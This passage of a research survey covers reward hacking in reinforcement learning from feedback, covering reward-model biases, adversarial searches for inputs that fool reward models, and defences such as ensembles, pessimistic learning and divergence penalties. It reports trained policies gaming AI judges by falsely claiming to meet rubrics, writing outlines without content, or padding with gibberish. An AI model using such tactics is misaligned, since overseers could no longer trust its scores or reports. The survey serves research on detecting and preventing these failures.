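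When responses are otherwise tied, a small scoring error can push the policy as hard as a large one. The rubric experiments described below use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven responses score 0.50, and an eighth scores 0.52 because it ends by announcing that it has covered every point. The eighth then gets a normalised score of +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. These values would be the same if the eighth had scored 0.90. If the same announcement raises the score on every prompt, the effect accumulates over training.

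### When a helper model is the weak point

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for making AI safe use a helper model to train or check a main system. FAR.AI's researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, so they assumed that helpers would have exploitable errors too. They concluded that a plan would fail if the main system had both the means and the incentive to exploit its helper.

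The means are computing power to search for errors and information about the helper. "Incentive" includes plain optimisation pressure. If training maximises the helper's score, exploiting the helper is part of the objective. The researchers gave their own subjective ratings for several kinds of plan:

| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
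| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI overseer that helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Model trained to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for auditing a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model trained to imitate examples only has to match them, so it has little to gain from exploits. An auditing tool supplies no training signal, but developers still put some optimization pressure on it if they use its results to decide which training runs to stop or which settings to change.

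The evidence for the premise came largely from image classifiers and from a superhuman Go program that lost to an adversarial policy. FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They therefore favoured methods that still work when the helper is faulty over attempts to make helpers robust.

### What fresh human feedback can fix

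Training on human feedback may already work with a fragile reward model, provided that people keep judging the policy's latest responses. When the policy finds an exploit, people see it in the samples and rate it poorly, and refitting the reward model on those ratings corrects the error. The reward model then only has to be right about the current policy's responses until the next labels arrive, not about every possible response. A more fragile reward model needs more labels, so the problem becomes sample efficiency, or how much the model learns from each label. People who make this argument expect larger models to learn more per label, and they add that a KL penalty slows the policy's drift between corrections.

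Fresh feedback can correct exploits only if the labels arrive in time. If an exploit appears in one response in 1,000, a team that labels 500 responses per round has a 39% chance of seeing it, while a training step that scores 4,096 responses will reward it about four times. FAR.AI's researchers accept that fresh feedback helps, but they see a significant risk that the policy will find exploits faster than people can correct them.

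Each correction also has to generalise. A modest number of labels is enough if marking down one false claim lowers the scores of all similar claims. But if every variant needs its own correction, the number of labels could grow exponentially, and using the reward model would be no better than scoring the responses by hand.

People must also be able to recognise the exploit, which the raters who saw only an agent's logs could not do. Mistakes must be reversible too, but once training has rewarded bad behaviour, further training might remove it or might only make it harder to notice. A cautious team could return the policy to its last checkpoint each time it refits the reward model, so that no version keeps what it learned from the error. This would require more labels, and the number of extra labels would be a useful measure of how fragile the reward model is.

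Finally, the reply protects only the policy. A team that reuses the finished reward model to filter another system's responses needs the model to be accurate on text that the labellers never saw. The reply also does little for developers who replaced human labels with AI judgements to save money, unless their AI judge can detect the exploits.

### Errors in five strong reward models

Some errors that a policy could exploit are already known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models. Four were recent and scored near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

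To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a longer correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased model would prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

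All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, they tended to score the confident one higher than the one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on these scores would reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

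Sycophancy also persisted in the models. Fein and colleagues found two more biases, which they describe as new. Scores depended on the order of the answer options and on how closely a response resembled the writing style of particular language models.

Some of these biases have a cheap remedy. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over answers that had a feature, such as hedging, subtracted the average over answers that lacked it, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then removed from every new representation:

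corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction greatly reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order, without a significant loss of accuracy on the benchmark. It even made hedging informative, because a model now scored the confident version higher when it ranked the plain answers correctly and the hedged version higher when it ranked them wrongly. The correction did not work for sycophancy and sensitivity to style, probably because no single direction captures them.

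These tests used fixed answers, so they show which errors exist but not how far a policy would exploit them. They also cover only biases that someone thought to test for.

### Training a reward model on attacks against it

A search algorithm can look for errors in a reward model that nobody has thought of. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Adv-RM, which trains a second policy solely to write bad responses that the target reward model scores highly.

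The difficulty is knowing which high-scoring responses are bad without asking a person. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. Two reward models usually agree on familiar kinds of text, so a response that one scores highly and the other scores very low is probably strange and probably poor. The attacking policy earns

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average score of ordinary responses to that prompt

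where R₁ is the target model's score, R₂ is the second model's, and λ is about 10. Below that average, it earns R₁ minus a large constant. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on both models earns −9, while one that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the other earns 20.5. The condition on R₁ is essential. When the researchers removed it, no attack met their strict test of success, presumably because the policy could earn plenty just by writing text that both models scored badly.

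The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion model did so for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion model for text without punctuation. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the attacking response above an ordinary one and a judge disagreed:

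| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nvidia 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nvidia 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the human judges, a policy that had simply trained for too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18–24% of the time. Ordinary overoptimisation often produced decent responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

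Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary response that scored above average and labeling the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop. The full procedure used 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

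The attack's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that this particular search found nothing more. The search can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly.

### How hard the attacker searches

REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), searches for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without training an attacker. A language model trained on the preference data proposes likely next words for a good response, and the search picks the word that lowers the reward model's score the most, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM reverses the search and uses a language model trained on flipped preferences.

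REFORM does this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. It keeps the new responses that reverse the ranking, adds them to the data with the right labels, and retrains. Retraining improved the reward models' robustness to padding, capitalised or misspelled harmful words, and repeated harmful phrases by 35–45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

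Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM also finds good responses that score too low. A policy can't exploit these errors, but they steer it away from good responses during training. Pathmanathan and Huang found that two simpler methods, random edits and edits suggested by a language model, could expose bad responses with high scores but not good responses with low ones.

Their robustness tests used edits of four known kinds, which is a much weaker challenge than an attacker who keeps trying. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gave the attacker far more room. They started from a rejected response and tried 256 edited versions at every step, for up to 512 steps, until one outscored the chosen response. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on several kinds of attack at once. In the table, the number in brackets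 is the average number of steps needed, with failures counted as 512:

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and duplicated, deleted or swapped words | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted into a good response | 2.3% | 0.03% |

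The inserted sentence counts as a success if it raised the score. The plausible word swaps still worked almost every time after training, though they took more steps. An evaluator who stopped sooner would have recorded many of these successes as failures, and Tamber and colleagues warn that weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is. An attack that stops working after two rounds of retraining could give the same false impression.

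Training a model to resist one kind of attack often did not protect it against others. A standard form of adversarial training, which makes small adversarial changes to the model's internal representation of words, did not reliably protect against inserted sentences. Combining methods protected against the widest range of attacks.

Making reward models more robust to deliberate attacks also improved reinforcement learning, but only modestly. Tamber and colleagues trained some 8-billion-parameter policies with an ordinary reward model and others with a strongly hardened one. The policies trained with the hardened model moved less far from their starting point. In direct comparisons, an AI judge preferred their responses 46% of the time and the other policies' responses 39–43% of the time, depending on the KL penalty.

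### Judges that give credit too easily

A rubric can reward a worse answer, even though it seems to make an AI judge harder to fool by having it check specific requirements. The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that easy criteria can then make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of ten easier items. An answer without the warning can still score 10/15, while an answer that gives the warning and meets four of the easier items scores 9/15.

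Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's progress on rubric-based rewards is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to grade its responses. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training graded the same responses on the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

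With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy had newly learned was how to earn credit it didn't deserve. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The true figures are probably higher, because the panel let a credit stand unless every member rejected it.

These figures are much worse than an ordinary accuracy test would suggest. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and gave undeserved credit in only 10% of its verdicts. The two percentages have different denominators, but training evidently concentrated on the cases where the judge was wrong.

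The researchers sorted about 53,000 cases of undeserved credit into three types of roughly equal size. In the first, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In the second, the judge inferred a statement that the response never made. In the third, the judge accepted something on the right topic that was not the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. A better judge of the same kind would therefore probably make fewer errors, but still make all three types.

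In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence on questions outside the training set. They graded an 8-billion-parameter policy every 20 steps with the training judge, again GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. On a medical benchmark, both scores rose until about step 240. The score from Claude then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

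At step 600, the training judge marked 41.5% of the medical criteria as met while Claude marked them as unmet. The reverse happened for only 2.5%. Random mistakes would have been split more evenly between the two directions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric shown, then compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the cheap judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

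### Answers that vouch for themselves

Several independent experiments found the same exploit, in which a response claims to meet the requirements and the judge accepts the claim. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy trained with a rubric-based reward model. Of its 541 responses to a test of precise instructions, 56 explicitly claimed compliance, compared with 1 for the untrained policy. The share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72% before training to 63% after.

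In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics, then trained it with an AI judge on science questions. By step 600 its average score was 0.830, but a keyword search flagged 75% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion. The average score over all responses dropped to 0.422. Also checking that the quotations existed and contained real content lowered it to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect most of the missing content but had not done so under its original instructions.

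One model was asked for a derivation in statistical physics. It wrote that its answer contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, and this response received full marks. A differently trained model gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

This habit may have come from the larger model's instructions, which told it to maximise the rubric score. In a separate run without that instruction, however, the policy learned a different trick, writing outlines of an answer with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" and leaving out the discussion. Regrading reduced that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362. When Wang, Shi and colleagues replaced the copying stage with one in which the larger model guided the student's own attempts word by word, regrading barely changed the scores (from 0.894 to 0.889).

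A policy seems to find an exploit sooner when the exploit accompanies good work more often. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge by adding 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature. They used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio for each feature, which is the odds of seeing it in a successful response divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. In their instruction-following task, policies began exploiting a bias towards certain words (odds ratio 1.09) around step 116, a bias towards a particular format (0.86) around step 301, and a bias towards self-praise (0.53) around step 478. A short training run can therefore show no exploitation only because it ended too soon. In two of the eight settings, the policy never found the planted bias.

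### Scoring with part of the rubric

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric, and the method adds no calls to the judge.

The idea is to make narrow gains unreliable. Suppose a response beats the rest of its group by 10 points. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, the average advantage becomes 5 points however the 10 were earned. But if they all came from one criterion, the advantage is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5. If they came from ten criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is only 1.6. In general, with dropout fraction f,

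variance = f(1 − f) × Σ (weight × lead on that criterion)²

so a response that is better in many ways sends a steadier signal than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation and not as a proven explanation.

The table gives Claude's average score over steps 400–600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marked as met:

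| | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: undeserved credit | Science: Claude's score | Science: undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 50% dropout | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 22 without it. At 60% dropout the benefit disappeared, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

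Many rubrics contain the same requirement twice in different words. Independent 50% dropout removes both copies only a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

All but one of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting. In the exception, the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, two runs with the same 50% dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% with the full rubric. One run therefore gained 3 points and the other gained nothing. Chance could also explain the other medical improvements and the gains from dropping blocks, which are all about 3 points or less, but it is less likely to explain the 7-point gain in science.

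Dropout should also do little against a response that makes general claims about its own quality. If the judge accepts "this answer meets every requirement" as evidence for each criterion, the sentence raises the score whichever criteria remain. This tactic cannot work on a program that counts words, or on a grader that must quote the relevant text and whose quotations are checked.

### Where a stronger judge goes wrong

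Several of these studies detect exploitation by comparing the evaluator used in training with another. Adv-RM uses a second reward model, the rubric studies use a more capable judge, and the regrading experiment uses the same judge with stricter instructions. Like experiments with gold models, these comparisons miss errors that both evaluators share.

Even large models make such errors. People judged 83% of the attacks on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model to be successful, while Llama 405B judged only 24% to be. Part of that difference arises because Llama's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Still, some of the texts with gibberish in the middle probably fooled Llama as well as the reward model.

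A stronger judge's scores also reflect the faults of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against its untrained version. The panel favoured the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but favoured the untrained version on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out, so training naturally led to longer answers with more claims.

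Some rubrics reward false answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models for questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, a response that invented a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training.

General benchmarks with AI judges can miss the damage too. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias in their instruction-following task by rewarding self-praise. The resulting policy scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

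Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias could not produce their result, because a constant error would shift Claude's curve without bending it downwards. They acknowledge that an error that changes with the policy could. Human graders offer a partial check. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel members matched expert graders about as well as experts match each other, though this agreement may not extend to heavily optimised responses. A judge kept out of the reward still loses some independence if developers use its scores to choose when to stop training, because they will tend to keep the checkpoints it happens to overrate.

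## Training methods that allow for errors in the reward

Developers can be sure that a learned reward is wrong somewhere without knowing where. Adversarial training removes errors that a search can find, but others will remain. Developers can also change how they train the policy so that the remaining errors do less damage. Every method of this kind still needs some information about the errors, such as which responses the raters have compared, where several reward models disagree, or how inaccurate the reward could be overall.

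### Choosing the best worst case

A pessimistic learner keeps every reward that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these candidates gives it, then picks the policy with the highest such score. (Minimax regret, by contrast, scores a policy by its largest shortfall from the best achievable reward.)

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a case where this rule works and the usual one fails. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a chatbot that answers medical questions. An answer may include a guessed diagnosis, which is truly worth −1, and a summary, which is worth 0.1:

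| Answer | True reward |
|---|---|
| Guess and summary | −0.9 |
| Guess only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Summary only | 0.1 |

Raters compare the first two answers thousands of times but compare "guess only" with "neither" just once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they have a 27% chance of preferring the guess. If they do, the maximum-likelihood reward (the one that makes the observed choices most probable) gives guessing a positive value. A policy that maximises this reward always guesses, and so loses at least 1 in true reward compared with the best answer. More comparisons of the first two answers don't help, because both contain a guess. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many of these comparisons raters make.

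The pessimistic learner avoids guessing because a single comparison does not rule out that guesses are harmful. It can estimate the value of a summary accurately from the thousands of other comparisons, so it chooses the summary alone, an answer no rater has seen. This works only because the example assumes that a summary is worth the same with or without a guess.

The general result also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. With n comparisons, the pessimistic policy then falls short of the best policy's true reward by at most

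constant × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n] × coverage coefficient

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient is small if raters have often compared responses that differ in the features the best policy relies on, and large if they rarely have. The guarantee is useful only if this coefficient stays bounded, which is the coverage condition. The data can leave bad responses almost unexamined, as they did with guesses, provided that they cover good ones. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

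Comparisons only reveal differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and the learner has to measure each response against a reference point. Otherwise, its uncertainty about the zero point could outweigh everything else. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference point.

For neural networks, nobody can compute the worst case over all plausible rewards exactly. When the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features, the bound also contains an error that more data doesn't remove. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. However, a policy can still exploit rare, extreme errors in the reward while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. Pessimism also doesn't protect against a consistent bias, such as a preference for flattery, because every reward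 that fits the data will share it.

### Reward models that disagree

An ensemble uses a few trained reward models in place of the full set of plausible rewards. The policy then trains on the lowest of their scores, or on the average score minus a multiple of the spread between scores.

In the earlier example with three responses, a reward model gave a score of 3 to C, a rare response whose true reward was −1. Suppose a second reward model agrees about A and B but gives C a score of 0. The table shows the optimal policy at two strengths of the KL penalty:

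| Score used in training | Score of C | Probability of C, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.25 | Probability of C, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 3 | 84% | −0.69 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.92 | 23% | 0.54 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.375 | 0.01% | 0.94 | under 0.001% | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.003% | 0.94 | under 0.001% | 1.00 |

Using the mean only delays the problem, while the two cautious rules remove it. They would not remove it if the second model had made nearly the same mistake and scored C at 2.8. The minimum would then be 2.8 and the variance only 0.01. At β = 0.25, even the policy trained on the minimum would produce C 70% of the time and have a true reward of −0.42.

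Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ensemble rules come from one formula:

effective reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average is over the ensemble's scores r. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the first correction to the mean is the variance divided by 2β.

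*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the three rules in 2023 with a gold model and ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. Under best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Overoptimisation did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

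Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch and made five reward models from each version. Within a task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two of them came from different pretraining runs, they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. (To make minimum and median scores meaningful, the researchers added a term to the training loss that pulled each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.)

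Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the best-of-n result higher than the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum of the members' scores generally did worse than the other ways of combining them.

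But the ensembles didn't prevent errors that all members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training summarizers for quality doubled the length of their summaries, while training them for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to rank, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

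Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for averages. When a policy is trained on the mean of n independently drawn reward models, its true reward approaches what it would be with an infinitely large ensemble as n grows. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. The limit is the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average zero, but any bias they share remains in full. The bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the constant can be as large as e²⁰/0.1, or nearly five billion, so the guarantee assures little under strong optimisation.

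Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), but running several large models throughout training takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because their members share most of one network. The members probably share more errors too, since even sharing a pretraining run made Eisenstein's ensembles less effective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that produces a calibrated range for each score. Guarantees for such ranges usually require new responses to resemble the ones used for calibration, and optimisation makes that less likely.

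Disagreement between people can also indicate that the reward may be unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever the members of an ensemble or the human raters disagree. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, but it too misses mistakes that everyone makes.

### Staying near behaviour that people have checked

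A reward model may be reliable on the reference policy's ordinary behaviour even if nobody knows where else it fails. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to bound the damage. Let X be the learned reward and Y the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let r be their correlation. The part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't account for is then

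Z = X − rY

which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy.

A new policy visits the same states and actions at different rates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change can raise the average of Z by at most √[(1 − r²) × χ²]. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, found by taking the ratio of the new visiting rate to the old one, subtracting 1, squaring, and averaging over the reference policy's visits. The average of Z is the average of X minus r times the average of Y, so rearranging gives

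gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × {gain in learned reward − √[(1 − r²) × χ²]}

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The bound requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do.

In the three-response example with only the first reward model, r is 0.88. Converted back to ordinary units, the bound gives:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Change in learned reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
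|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | +0.08 | at least +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 5.5 | +0.27 | at least −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 5.42 | 705 | +1.92 | at least −1.52 | −1.44 |

The bound is unusually tight here because almost all of the error is in C. The table also shows why the chi-squared divergence is a better penalty than the KL divergence. At β = 0.25, C is 840 times as likely as before. Its contribution to the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, while its contribution to the chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself.

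To use the bound, developers need an estimate of r, which they can get by having people carefully judge a sample of the reference policy's ordinary behaviour. They don't need to know that C exists. But if the people judging share the reward model's biases, the estimate of r will be too high and the gain calculated from the bound may not be real. A policy with a positive bound is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, but there may be no such policy.

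For agents that act over many steps, a penalty that compares a policy's actions with those of a reference policy can miss large changes in the states the agent reaches. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The actions stayed similar, but the small differences accumulated until the patient's typical glucose level was far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state, detects this change. The researchers prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't, in general, give a guarantee comparable to that of an occupancy penalty. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

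Visiting rates are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on visits | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
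|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Most of the improvement in insulin dosing came from penalising visits instead of actions. The chat model scored 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the best penalty strengths. A real team couldn't do this, but the chi-squared penalty on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths. In the pandemic task, the penalised policies scored far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward.

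### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues assume that developers know the largest possible angle θ between the learned and true rewards, treated as arrows in the space of visit counts. If a training step is at an angle φ to the learned arrow, it could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true one. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the step might lower the true reward. Training should therefore stop when

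gain in learned return per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the learned arrow

In the earlier example of a model that writes code and flatters users, the learned reward was 3p + q and the true reward 3p − q, where p is the probability of working code and q the probability of flattery. The arrows are 37° apart and the learned arrow has length 3.16, so the threshold is 1.9. The learned reward rises by 3.16 per unit of distance until every program works, and then by only 1 as flattery increases. Because 1 is below the threshold, the rule stops training when every program works. The true reward is 2.33 at that point and would fall to 2 if training continued to the end. A model that always wrote working code and never flattered would earn 3, but the training path doesn't reach that point.

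The rule guarantees that training stops before the true reward falls, for any true reward within the angle θ of the learned reward. But it can also stop training too early. Suppose the friendlier answers do help users and the true reward is 3p + 2q, which is also within 37° of the learned reward. Training then stops at the same point, with a true reward of 4.33, when continuing would have given 5. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the learned reward was more accurate.

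If developers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. In the coding example, assuming a limit of 15° would set the threshold at 0.8, and training would continue until the model always flattered. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and the researchers tested it only in small artificial ones.

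### Prompts unlike the training data

Tests of these defences usually draw the policy's prompts from the same source as the reward model's training data, which makes the reward model's task easier than it may be in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the prompts and training data from different datasets in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They tested two defences that change the reward model itself. GRM also trains the reward model to generate text, so that it keeps more of its general knowledge of language. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length.

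GRM and ODIN each failed one of the two tests. With GRM, the gold reward rose during reinforcement learning but fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling. With ODIN, it fell during reinforcement learning but rose modestly in best-of-n sampling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did better with a reward model that learned from ordinary comparisons and also predicted ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They argue that it is harder for a policy to raise its score without improving its responses when the reward model has to distinguish several kinds of quality.

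The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts. The gold model was trained on the same dataset that supplied the new prompts, while the other reward models were trained on different judgements. Some of the decline may therefore reflect differences in what the two sets of raters liked. Still, the results give developers a reason to test a defence on prompts from a new source before relying on it.

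### Correcting the reward during training

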